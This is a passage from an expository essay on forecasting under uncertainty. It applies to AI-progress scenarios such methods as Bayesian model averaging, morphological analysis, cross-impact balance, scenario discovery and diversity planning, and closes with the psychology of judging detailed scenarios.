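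A forecaster should therefore spend at least as much effort on the relationship between the drivers as on the odds for each. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a spending stall at 20% and another puts it at 60%. If the drivers are independent, the two experts' forecasts have standard deviations of 1.61 and 1.76, although their central forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Disagreement about the correlation between the drivers could move the standard deviation anywhere from 0.73 to 2.41 without changing the mean.

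Summarizing a forecast by its mean and variance can also hide its shape. When the drivers rise and fall together, nearly all the outcomes cluster around 3.4 or 8.0. The mean is 5.7, but the chance of an outcome within 0.7 of it is only about 1%, so a forecast of "5.7, give or take 2.4" would wrongly suggest that outcomes near 5.7 are likely.

The share of uncertainty that a method captures depends on the question as well as the method. When the drivers offset each other, sampling from a single storyline captures more than 90% of the variance in effective compute. It captures much less of the variance in training compute, which is all an electricity company would care about. The standard deviation of training compute is 0.5 in the original storyline, but 1.35 across the two storylines.

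A critic could object that the four storylines are only different numbers in one equation, and that a forecaster could get the same total by widening the ranges. Raising the standard deviation of each yearly rate from 0.1 to about 0.25 would bring the total to 1.78. In the published discussion of Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician John Pratt similarly argued that structural uncertainty differs from parameter uncertainty only in analytical form, and Draper agreed.

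A single wide range is enough to calculate a variance. But a forecaster needs some reason to choose 0.25 over 0.1, and that reason usually comes from thinking about what could make the rate change. The range also gives the forecaster no early signs to watch for.

### The price of oil in 1986

Draper applied the formula to a real set of forecasts. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They used ten econometric models under 12 scenarios. They described one scenario, the reference scenario, as a "plausible median case" and warned readers not to treat its prices as a forecast.

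Under the reference scenario, the ten models gave an average price of about $39 a barrel for 1986. The differences between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like these.

He then calculated what the range would have been with all 12 scenarios included. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual conditions had to occur together. The mean rose to $46 and the standard deviation to about $30. The variance had three parts:

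| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario comes true | 354 | about 40% |
| Which model is right, given the scenario | 363 | about 40% |
| How far the price strays from the forecast, given the scenario and the model | 178 | about 20% |
| **Total** | **895** | |

Draper calls the last source predictive uncertainty. It covers the error that would remain even with the right scenario and model, so it is distinct from parameter uncertainty. The forum had not estimated it, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25% for the price around each forecast. At 5%, the lowest figure he considered, this part of the variance would have been only about 7.

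The variance between models under the reference scenario was 64, about 7% of Draper's total. Anyone who relied on that scenario ignored most of the uncertainty in the forum's own work.

Even so, the wider forecast did not do very well. Draper's 90% range ran from $20 to $92, and his model gave only a 1% chance of a price below $14. The actual price of $13 was just 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, but most of the added spread was on the high side. In one scenario, demand hardly responds to price and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, cuts production sharply, giving an average price of $121. Draper gave this scenario a 4% chance, yet by the figures in his paper it contributes about half of the total variance, nearly all of it from prices that moved the forecast away from what happened.

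Another scenario combined weak demand, a technological breakthrough and extra OPEC capacity. Draper says it was rather like what happened, and it got the direction right, but its average price was $29, more than twice the actual price.

Draper argues that decision-makers would have hedged much more if they had seen his range. This is plausible, since the range at least made a price of $20 look possible. He also argues that all the information behind the range was available in 1980. That is true of the scenarios and models, but he chose the probabilities after he knew the price. He tested other probabilities and reached similar conclusions, but the two alternatives he printed gave the $121 scenario 3% and 5%, so they barely tested the most important assumption, which was the probability of that scenario.

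### Whether data can supply the probabilities

When there is relevant data, a forecaster can use *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. Culka (2016) applies it to uncertain inputs in energy scenarios. Draper's other example of the technique is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed on a cold morning.

The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six models of how temperature affects the seals. The model in which temperature has no effect had a probability of only 0.5% given the data. The other five fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of seal erosion ranged from 54% to 97%. Averaging them gave a central estimate of 88%, the same as in an earlier analysis based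 on one model, but widened the 90% range from 50–100% to 33–100%.

AI forecasters are in a similar position when several growth curves fit the same measurements but give different dates. More data may not help as much as they expect. Michael Lavine, another statistician who commented on the paper, pointed out that thousands more flights in warm weather would eventually have put all the probability on one model. The calculated uncertainty at 31°F would then have fallen to zero, even though nobody had launched a shuttle in the cold.

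### The dispute over probabilities

For questions such as future carbon emissions or AI investment, most of the weights must come from judgement. Climate researchers have argued for years about whether anyone should supply them. In 2000, a team working for the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, built with six computer models, and said it was not possible to assign a likelihood to any of them.

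Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, disagreed in *Nature* in 2001. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary, he argued that decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. He and Mastrandrea later worked on the problem directly in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (2005).

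Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. The IPCC groups their position with that of *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). On this view, climate change involves *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, its input probabilities, or how to value the results. The probabilities experts supply in these conditions may describe the world badly and lead governments to prepare for too few possibilities.

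The oil forecasts support Schneider's claim about readers. The forum declined to give probabilities and warned against treating the reference scenario as a forecast. Yet people who relied only on that scenario's prices were in effect giving the other 11 scenarios a probability of zero.

Experts would not necessarily supply good probabilities. The real price fell below the bottom 1% of Draper's forecast, even though he had hindsight. Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision-makers will find expert probabilities most credible when these fit their existing values and priorities. If so, official figures might give a minister's existing view more authority without improving it.

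David Cox was one of two other statisticians who objected in the discussion of Draper's paper. He had chaired the group behind a 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales, which set out 11 models with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. He asked where probabilities for those models would have come from, and feared "an air of bogus quantification". Draper answered that a government with a fixed budget has to divide it between AIDS and everything else. He argued that if statisticians stop at a chart of 11 curves, officials will have to weight the curves themselves and will do it by intuition.

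John Tukey accepted that forecasters should compare several models, but he wanted them to judge each one reasonable or unreasonable and then plan for the worst of the reasonable ones. He was concerned that adding similar models could make a forecast look more certain than it was. In the effective compute example, adding four slight variations on the original storyline and giving all eight storylines equal weight lowers the standard deviation from 1.78 to about 1.36, even though there is no new evidence.

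Draper proposed that near-duplicate storylines share the probability that one of them would have had alone. This works, but somebody has to decide which storylines are duplicates. He also objected to planning for the worst case, because a government with many problems and limited money can't afford to do so for all of them at once.

Both sides of the dispute can accept a compromise in which decision-makers ask how likely a storyline would have to be to change their decision. Lempert and colleagues chart this for climate policy, showing how probable severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be for a different strategy to become better.

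The same calculation is easy for effective compute. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now to avoid a $10 billion loss if effective compute grows by more than seven powers of ten in five years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such growth is above 10%. That chance is about 92% in the storyline where both drivers are fast, and no more than 6% in any other. The government should spend the money if the fast storyline has a probability of at least 11%, however the remaining probability is divided among the other storylines. An expert who gives the fast storyline a 20% probability and one who gives it 60% would therefore give the same advice.

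Someone still has to judge whether the probability of the fast storyline is above or below 11%. But that is much easier than estimating the exact probability, and people are more likely to agree on the answer.

### Scenarios or numbers for AI

Vipul Naik discussed a version of this dispute as it applies to AI in *Claim* (2014). Naik, who was studying forecasting under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that most of the effort should go into scenarios.

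His main reason was the size of the uncertainty. A forecast of AI has to combine uncertainty about hardware and software, and informed people disagreed enormously. In a 2009 conversation, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Naik argued that surveys asking experts for dates give a false sense of precision, and that asking for detailed scenarios makes experts think about how the parts of the problem fit together.

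He conceded that quantitative forecasts are easier to score, and he thought they could be very valuable over short periods, when forecasters have time to learn from their mistakes. He also admitted that people who write detailed scenarios may slip into make-believe, and that some prefer scenarios because they fear being proved wrong.

The commenter jbash replied that this was a false choice and asked, "Why wouldn't you do both?" jbash also found Naik's arguments against numbers more convincing than those for scenarios, and suggested that neither method might be any good.

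Naik is right that a survey answer such as "2045" can hide a lack of thought, which is a reason to write storylines before choosing probabilities. The probabilities are still needed, because a set of AI scenarios with no weights wouldn't help a reader decide between Yudkowsky's timescale of decades and Aaronson's of millennia. Naik also points out that forecasters in other fields use scenarios more often as they look further ahead. This is weak evidence that scenarios work, because long-range ones are also the hardest to prove wrong.

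He suggested writing scenarios in steps of 10 to 15 years, so that people could check the first step before relying on the rest. Three scenarios per step would give 27 paths after three steps, although Naik noted that some would merge. For example, slow early progress followed by fast progress can lead to the same outcome as the reverse. A forecaster could also attach probabilities to the first step alone, where feedback would come soonest.

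The post quotes another compromise from Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. This limits the probabilities without specifying them exactly. A forecaster could likewise give each storyline a range of probabilities and report how much the result changes across that range.

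The commenter Jbash raised a doubt about both methods that is harder to answer, asking whether understanding the future of AI would change anything Naik did. A forecast has probably served its purpose once every plausible set of weights leads to the same decision, but there was little reason to start one if no result could change that decision.

### Storylines nobody thought of

All of these calculations leave out any future that the forecaster did not imagine. A storyline missing from the list has a probability of zero, and nothing in the formula shows that it is missing.

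Forecasters cannot include every possible model because there are far too many. Draper considers a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. A forecaster who assumed nothing about how they were related would need a probability for each of 1,024 possible sequences, and could not estimate those probabilities from ten observations. Draper recommends adding alternatives that are plausible given the evidence and would substantially change the forecast. This helps forecasters choose between the ideas they have.

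They could also reserve some probability for "other", but Draper asks how much it should be and where it should go. In the effective compute example, suppose the forecaster gives an unknown fifth storyline a 10% chance and the same spread as the others. If its average is 5.7, the total standard deviation falls slightly, to 1.70. If its average is 12, the total standard deviation rises to 2.54. The forecaster would have to choose an average without knowing anything about the storyline. Draper asks how much probability an oil forecaster should have given to something like the 1973 embargo several years beforehand, and says the problem "has no solution".

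Testing a plan against many scenarios also depends on the models and ranges that analysts choose, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. They advise reviewers to ask which plausible alternatives the analysts neglected.

Decision-makers can at least avoid committing too early. In his reply to Cox, Draper suggested that a government facing the AIDS projections in 1987 could have started buildings suitable for either AIDS hospitals or some other public purpose. By 1990, some of the 11 curves would have proved wrong, and the government could have decided then how to use the buildings. It would have had the same choice if the epidemic had followed a curve that was not on the chart.

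## Searching large numbers of driver combinations by computer

Some futures that forecasters overlook are unusual combinations of drivers they have already listed. A computer can generate every combination, but the full list is usually far too long to read, so analysts have developed several ways to shorten it.

### From 486 combinations to 15 million

Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used five variables. According to Convergence Analysis, four of them have three possible values each: which input matters most to AI progress, how fast progress is, how capable the systems are, and how many developers are at a similar level. The fifth has six values and covers whether those developers are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. A summary of the work, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition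 Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), also lists the technical design of AI systems. If that variable had three values too, there would be 1,458 combinations.

At one minute each, a person could read 486 combinations in about eight hours. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 drivers, including how widely AI systems spread, which region leads, and how far companies coordinate on safety. Together, these drivers have 47 possible values, which give 15,116,544 combinations. Reading them all at the same speed would take one person about 126 working years.

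Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, in *Energy scenario choices*, cite the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and suggest that even experts may not be able to compare many more scenarios than that. Studies can easily exceed this limit. In 1994, Britain's Energy Technology Support Unit produced 18 scenarios by combining three assumptions about discount rates with six sets of conditions, such as low fuel prices or strong environmental concern without nuclear power.

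The 47 values in the 14-driver grid form only 1,020 pairs across different drivers, few enough for a patient team to judge one by one. Two of the methods in this table use such judgements, while the other two need a model of how events unfold.

| Method | What people supply | What the computer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Pairs of values that can't occur together | Combinations that contain no such pair |
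| Cross-impact balance | Scores for how each driver's state helps or hinders the others | Combinations whose parts support each other |
| Scenario discovery | A model, ranges for its inputs, and a plan to test | The ranges in which the plan tends to fail |
| Diversity planning | Possible events, and what must be true before each one | One sequence of events for each different ending |

### Removing contradictions

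*Morphological analysis* starts with a list of drivers and a few possible values for each. Analysts go through the pairs of values and mark those that can't occur together. The computer then deletes every combination that contains a marked pair.

A small grid might have three drivers. Spending on computing power can rise, stall or collapse. People or AI systems can do most of the AI research. The market can have a few firms or many. This gives 12 combinations, and 16 pairs of values from different drivers to judge.

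Suppose the analysts mark two pairs as incompatible. They think AI systems can't do most of the research if spending collapses, because automated research needs a lot of computing power. They also think a market with rising spending can't have many firms, because few could afford to keep up.

| Spending | People do research, few firms | People do research, many firms | AI does research, few firms | AI does research, many firms |
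|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rises** | Kept | Deleted | Kept | Deleted |
| **Stalls** | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Collapses** | Kept | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |

Eight combinations remain, but whether they are the right eight depends on the judgements used to delete the others. One of these judgements, that automated research needs a lot of computing power, settles a structural question. It is also the causal story behind Whitfill and colleagues' model. Someone who thinks AI systems could speed up research without more hardware would keep both of the combinations that this judgement deletes.

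One such mistake can remove many futures from a large grid. If two drivers have three values each, marking one pair of their values as contradictory deletes a ninth of all combinations, or about 1.7 million out of 15 million. The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis, among other methods, for its AI scenarios. It excluded some worlds with a Chinese developer far ahead, which shows how easily an assumption can be treated as a contradiction.

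Checking only pairs of values can also leave impossible combinations in the grid. For example, any two of stalled spending, automated research and many firms are compatible. But if automated research needs a lot of computing power, stalled spending might leave enough for only a few firms to do it, in which case all three values could not occur together.

Removing contradictions would probably still have left Kilian and colleagues with too many combinations to compare, so they surveyed experts in the public and private sectors about how likely different developments were and how each would affect risk. According to Convergence Analysis, they then used a computerised form of morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. They named these *balancing act*, *accelerating change*, *shadow intelligent networks* and *emergence*, and described each.

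Four scenarios are easy to compare, but clustering expert forecasts, unlike removing contradictions, can leave out a possible future because few experts expect it. For example, the survey found confidence in a world of many interacting AI systems and more uncertainty about a single powerful one. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios predict only as well as the forecasts behind them. It also doubts those forecasts, because AI experts disagree widely and change their answers when researchers word the question differently.

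### Keeping combinations that would last

Some combinations of conditions are possible but may not last. For example, AI could progress rapidly under loose rules, but this might alarm the public enough to make governments tighten the rules. *Cross-impact balance*, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, identifies combinations that would not undermine themselves in this way.

Analysts score how strongly each state of a driver pushes the other drivers towards one state or another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. In this example, which uses invented scores, a positive score favours high spending, fast algorithmic progress or strict rules, and a negative score favours low spending, slow progress or loose rules.

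| If this is true | Effect on spending | Effect on algorithms | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is high | – | +2 | +1 |
| Spending is low | – | −2 | −1 |
| Algorithms improve fast | +2 | – | +2 |
| Algorithms improve slowly | −2 | – | −2 |
| Rules are strict | −1 | −1 | – |
| Rules are loose | +1 | +1 | – |

To test a combination, the computer adds up the scores each driver receives from the other two. One combination is high spending, fast algorithms and strict rules. Spending receives +2 from the fast algorithms and −1 from the strict rules, for a total of +1. Algorithms also get +1, and rules get +3. Each total favours the state its driver is already in, so the combination passes.

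If the rules are loose instead, spending and algorithms both pass with totals of +3. But the rules also total +3, which favours strict ones, so this combination fails because the other two drivers would push governments to tighten the rules. The only other combination that passes is low spending, slow algorithms and loose rules, with totals of −1, −1 and −3. So two of the eight possible combinations remain.

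The result can depend on a single score. If one expert thinks strict rules would discourage investors more, and changes the rules' effect on spending from −1 to −3, the total for spending in the fast future falls from +1 to −1. That future then fails, and only the slow one remains. The analysts would have removed every future with rapid progress by changing one number that nobody can measure. The 14-driver grid would need 2,040 such numbers, two for each pair of values, because each value can affect the other.

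The method is good for testing scenarios that people have already written. Schweizer describes in *Energy Fellowship Report* how she tested the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios in her doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University. The IPCC had presented them as equally plausible, but she found that some described self-reinforcing trends while others described unstable periods of transition.

The lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent when Schweizer gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system, which suggests that these scenarios depended on policies the original set had not treated as a driver. She also found highly carbon-intensive futures that were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. Emissions in some of them might have exceeded anything in the IPCC's set. The search therefore cast doubt on some of the IPCC's scenarios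 and identified futures that the scenario writers may have missed.

Schweizer concluded that scenario writers should systematically explore all combinations instead of relying on intuition alone. Her results support this, but they do not show that the carbon-intensive futures were the most likely, because a combination can be very stable even if the world is unlikely to reach it.

Ignoring unstable combinations can also be a mistake, especially in a ten-year forecast. In the example above, the combination of high spending, fast algorithms and loose rules fails the test. But governments might take eight years to tighten the rules, and by then most of the forecast period would be over.

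### Finding where a plan fails

*Scenario discovery* starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it would fail. Analysts need a model that predicts how the plan would turn out, and a wide range for each uncertain driver. As in a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws driver values from these ranges and runs the model thousands of times. It marks every case in which the plan fails, then looks for a few driver ranges that contain most of the failures and few of the successes.

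Suppose a government has a plan for regulating AI that would fail if effective compute grew by more than seven powers of ten in five years. A computer tests the plan in 6,400 cases, spread evenly across a range for each driver. Training compute grows by 0 to 0.8 powers of ten a year (up to about 6.3-fold), and algorithmic efficiency by 0.2 to 1.0 powers of ten a year (about 1.6-fold to tenfold). The price of electricity also varies, but has no effect in this simple model. The plan fails when the two growth rates add up to more than 1.4 powers of ten a year, which happens in about 800 cases.

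One common search algorithm, the *patient rule induction method*, starts with a box that contains all the cases. It tries removing a thin slice, such as 5% of the cases, from either end of each driver's range. It makes whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the remaining cases. In this example, it would keep removing the cases with the slowest growth in compute or algorithms. Removing cases by electricity price would barely change the share of failures, because the plan fails about equally often at every price.

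The analysts can then choose among boxes of different sizes:

| Growth per year inside the box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Share of all failures | Share of cases inside that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 2.5×, algorithms above 4× | 1,600 | 800 | 100% | 50% |
| Compute above 3.2×, algorithms above 5× | 900 | 700 | 88% | 78% |
| Compute above 4×, algorithms above 6.3× | 400 | 400 | 50% | 100% |

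The largest box contains every failure, but the plan works in half of its cases. The smallest contains only failures but misses half of the total. Most analysts would probably choose the middle box. None of the boxes separates failures from successes perfectly, because failure depends on the sum of the two growth rates, so very fast growth in one can make up for slower growth in the other.

To become a scenario, the middle box still needs an explanation of why compute would more than triple each year while algorithms improved more than fivefold. AI products might earn enough to pay for larger data centres while AI systems take over much of the research, or two governments might be racing each other and paying for both the data centres and the research. People write these storylines after the computer has found the box.

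Scenario discovery combines the two methods of representing uncertainty. A computer samples numbers in a model, as in single-storyline sampling, and people then write different causal stories for the results that matter. This is sensible because people spend their time explaining futures that would change a decision. But they can explain only the failures that the model's equations can produce, so it helps to draw cases from several rival models.

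The choice of ranges can also hide every failure. If the analysts had assumed that algorithms could improve at most fourfold a year, the sum of the two growth rates could not have exceeded 1.4, and the plan would have worked in all 6,400 cases. That limit is below the top of the twofold-to-sixfold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for past progress, though it might have seemed generous.

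One remedy is to write down reasons for extreme values before setting the ranges. Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. In her high case, a hotter and drier climate increased the need for air conditioning and desalination, while people switched from fossil fuels to electricity. Wide use of long-range plug-in hybrid cars added about 40% to a projection based on past trends, air conditioning about 10%, and heat pumps 8%. In her low case, the climate changed little and better efficiency cut expected demand by 40%. Her range was much wider than those in the US Energy Information Administration's 2008 and 2009 outlooks, which allowed for little technological change by 2030.

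The plan fails in 800 of the 6,400 cases, but this doesn't mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing. The analysts spread the cases evenly to explore the ranges, not because they thought every growth rate was equally likely. Someone still has to judge whether the box is likely enough to justify changing the plan.

People can also write the storylines before the computer takes its samples. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) propose this for deciding how many military vehicles of each type an army should buy. Planners first design several scenarios, each with a different structure for the future. The computer then samples many cases within each scenario, generates a list of tasks for each case, and looks for fleets that could complete them cheaply. Finally, it tests every fleet on every case from every scenario and adds up the cost of the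 tasks left undone.

Abbass and colleagues warn against judging a fleet by its average result, because the cases are different possible futures, not repeated measurements of the same one. They also warn that planning for the worst case can lead an army to buy too much. Since a search may need millions of calculations, they prefer a quick approximate method to a slow exact one. Starting with written scenarios ensures that the samples include different causes, but limits them to causes that planners have thought of. The published case study is hypothetical, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that the procedure leads to better purchases.

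### One sequence of events for each ending

A combination of conditions doesn't include the steps that lead to it from the present. *Polyscene* presents a program designed to find these steps through *diversity planning*, a search for plans that differ from each other in some chosen respect. The analyst describes the actors, their goals, the possible events, and what must be true before each event. The analyst also chooses the drivers that distinguish one ending from another and sets a maximum number of events.

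The program then searches the possible sequences. It rejects a sequence if an actor does something for no reason, if an event is unconnected to the rest of the story, or if two conditions contradict each other. It also rejects sequences in which nothing the organisation cares about has changed by the end, or in which the drivers end up as the organisation expected. From the rest, it keeps one sequence for each different ending.

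In a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972, the search reduces 14 possible sequences of events to two. The possible events include a war between Egypt and Israel, American supplies for Israel, an oil embargo, a split among the oil producers, and economic growth. Each sequence has at most three events, and one has none. In one of the two remaining sequences, war leads the United States to resupply Israel, and the producers respond with an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the economy grows. The researchers based these events on the real embargo of 1973, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

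A harder case used data from before 1 January 2021 and covered possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 possible endings. The program used news reports and other records to describe relations between the countries. It could choose from 65 types of event, with at most five events per sequence, and it found eight endings.

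| Wars at the end of the sequence | Did these wars happen by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes |
| Iran–Israel | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Yes |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Yes, both |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Russia–United States and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | No |
| Russia–United States | No |

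The researchers scored the results pair by pair. Five pairs go to war in at least one sequence, and three of them actually fought. None of the ten pairs that stay at peace in every sequence went to war.

The score is much lower if each ending has to be right about all 15 pairs at once. Russia and Ukraine were at war from February 2022 until the end of the period, so Iran never fought Israel or the United States while Russia and Ukraine were at peace. Only one of the eight endings, with a Russia–Ukraine war and no others, matched the real situation at any time.

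The set also missed the overlaps between the war in Ukraine and the wars involving Iran, because its limit of five events was too low to reach them. Raising the limit to seven adds three endings, including one with both a Russia–Ukraine war and an Iran–United States war. But each new ending has only two wars, so none matches June 2025, when there were three at once.

The program's starting data also make the pair-by-pair result less impressive. They listed three pairs as hostile and four as tense in January 2021, and all three wars broke out among those seven pairs. Picking five of the seven at random would have included all three wars about 29% of the time. The researchers also chose the countries and types of event after the wars had happened, and they counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They present the exercise as an illustration, not an independent test, which seems right.

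A second set of searches covered disruption to shipping through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. It produced three endings for each route, or 12 in total. Three of these had happened by 1 January 2026 and eight had not. The researchers didn't count the other one, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set the program's thresholds.

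The Suez search missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production in Europe when ships avoided the Red Sea and parts arrived late. In the program, a manufacturer stops production only after a disruption, several late deliveries and the use of its spare stock, a sequence of more than five events.

The program reached some of the correct endings through the wrong storyline. In its version of the Red Sea diversion, ships change route because the Suez Canal is blocked, and the authorities later clear it. The real cause was attacks on ships. At Panama, the program again used a blockage and sent ships through the Strait of Magellan. In reality there was a drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which was not among the program's possible events. In the Russia–Ukraine sequence, Ukraine asks Iran for support,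 although the starting data described Ukraine and Iran as hostile to each other.

This happens because the program treats two sequences with the same ending as duplicates and keeps whichever one it reaches first. A manufacturer that chose its early signs from the Panama sequence would have watched for a blocked canal instead of low water. Wack wanted scenarios to describe different worlds, but a search like this can discard one because it ends the same way as another. The researchers plan to let analysts choose which sequence represents each ending. Analysts could also make the cause of the disruption a driver, so that a drought and an attack would count separately.

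### Whether AI has too many unknowns

Stefan Michel, a professor of management, argues in IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) that AI has too many connected unknowns for these methods to work. He listed 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and asked ChatGPT how many combinations they had, which it gave as 16,777,239. Michel concluded that nobody could follow so many, and that companies should learn by using AI and adapt as they go.

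The number is off by 23. If each of the 24 technologies either takes off or doesn't, there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. The error hardly matters, and neither does the size of the total. Kilian and colleagues began with nearly as many combinations and ended with four scenarios. The 24 technologies form only 276 pairs, and many combinations would lead a company to make the same decision.

Michel also argues that scenario planning works best with a single unknown, and gives Shell and the price of oil as his example. But the price depended on many other things, and Shell's planners dealt with them by working out how they were related, without examining every combination.

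He also argues that technologies can affect one another in ways nobody could foresee from current trends, and this point is harder to answer. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both rely on judgements about pairs, so they can easily miss an effect that needs three drivers at once. Scenario discovery can find such effects, but only if the model's equations can produce them. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that rapid feedback loops, in which progress speeds up further progress, complicate long-range scenario planning, which is partly why it combined structured methods with expert judgement.

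A company that learns by doing still needs scenarios, because it has to decide which experiments to run and how much to spend before it knows the results. Michel's argument does support repeating the search often. The computing is easy to repeat, since the conflict search in *Polyscene* took about eight seconds on a laptop and a script can update its starting data from the news. But a repeated search can't include an event that nobody has described, so people would also have to keep revising the list of events.

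## How reading and writing scenarios affects people's judgement

Somebody has to read scenarios and judge how likely each one is, whether people wrote them by hand or found them by computer. Psychologists have found that the way a scenario is described can distort that judgement. Extra detail can make a story seem more probable, which is a danger for a forecast that relies on one long storyline. A set of many scenarios is open to a different distortion, because splitting an event into named parts can raise the total probability people give it.

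### Why a detailed story seems likely

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people can judge a specific category to be more common than a general one that includes it when the specific one is easier to imagine. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, so the second number should have been at least as high.

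The same thing happens with stories about people. In the best-known test, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they ranked eight statements about her by probability, they placed "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller" on average. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and statistics made the same mistake.

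Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. In a similar pair of questions, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% drop in American oil consumption raised the estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%.

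Each test's result could have an explanation other than a mistake in reasoning. People who see both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". The forecasters couldn't have made this misreading, because each group saw only one version, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. But some of them might not have thought of an invasion until they read about it, and learning of a new cause could reasonably lead them to give a higher estimate. That can't explain the Linda result, because those participants saw both statements. Neither explanation covers both tests, so the mistake is probably real, although learning may account for some of the effect on forecasts.

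Suppose a reader thinks an AI takeover by 2030 has a 5% chance, then reads *AI 2027* and gives that particular story a 10% chance. If the story taught her about a route she had overlooked, she should raise her estimate for a takeover by any route to at least 10%. If she still believes the 5%, she has overrated the story. She can only notice the conflict if she wrote down the 5% before reading.

Adding events such as a leaked memo and a committee vote to a scenario makes it easier for many readers to believe, even though each added event lowers the probability that the whole scenario will come true.

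### Why the probabilities of many scenarios add up to too much

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, s, which depends on how much evidence for it comes to mind. When people compare A with B, they judge the probability of A to be:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

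A description that names the parts of an event usually has more support than one that doesn't. If A₁ and A₂ are the two ways in which A can happen, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, students estimated what share of American deaths had various causes. Those asked about "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, which adds up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so naming the parts brought the total closer to the truth. But when the students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, the total rose from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of under 10%. Splitting an event into parts therefore helps when people have underestimated it, but otherwise makes their estimates less accurate.

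The same formula shows how a scenario author could influence a reader without meaning to. Suppose a slowdown in AI progress has a support of 3 for some reader, and continued progress has a support of 7, so the reader puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| What the author describes in detail | Support for a slowdown | Support for continued progress | Judged chance of a slowdown |
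|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Three causes of a slowdown | 4.5 | 7 | 39% |
| Three routes to continued progress | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Convergence Analysis' list of seven routes to transformative AI by 2035 could have this effect. The theory predicts that reading the list would make the outcome seem more likely, even to someone who already knew about the routes.

When a reader judges more than two scenarios separately, the probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose four scenarios each have a support of 1. A reader who judges one alone compares it with a vague "something else", which might have a support of 2, even though the other three scenarios have a combined support of 3 when listed. Each scenario then gets a probability of 1/3, for a total of 133%. The reader can divide each probability by the total so that they add up to 100%, but an outcome that appears in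 more scenarios than its rivals will still have an advantage.

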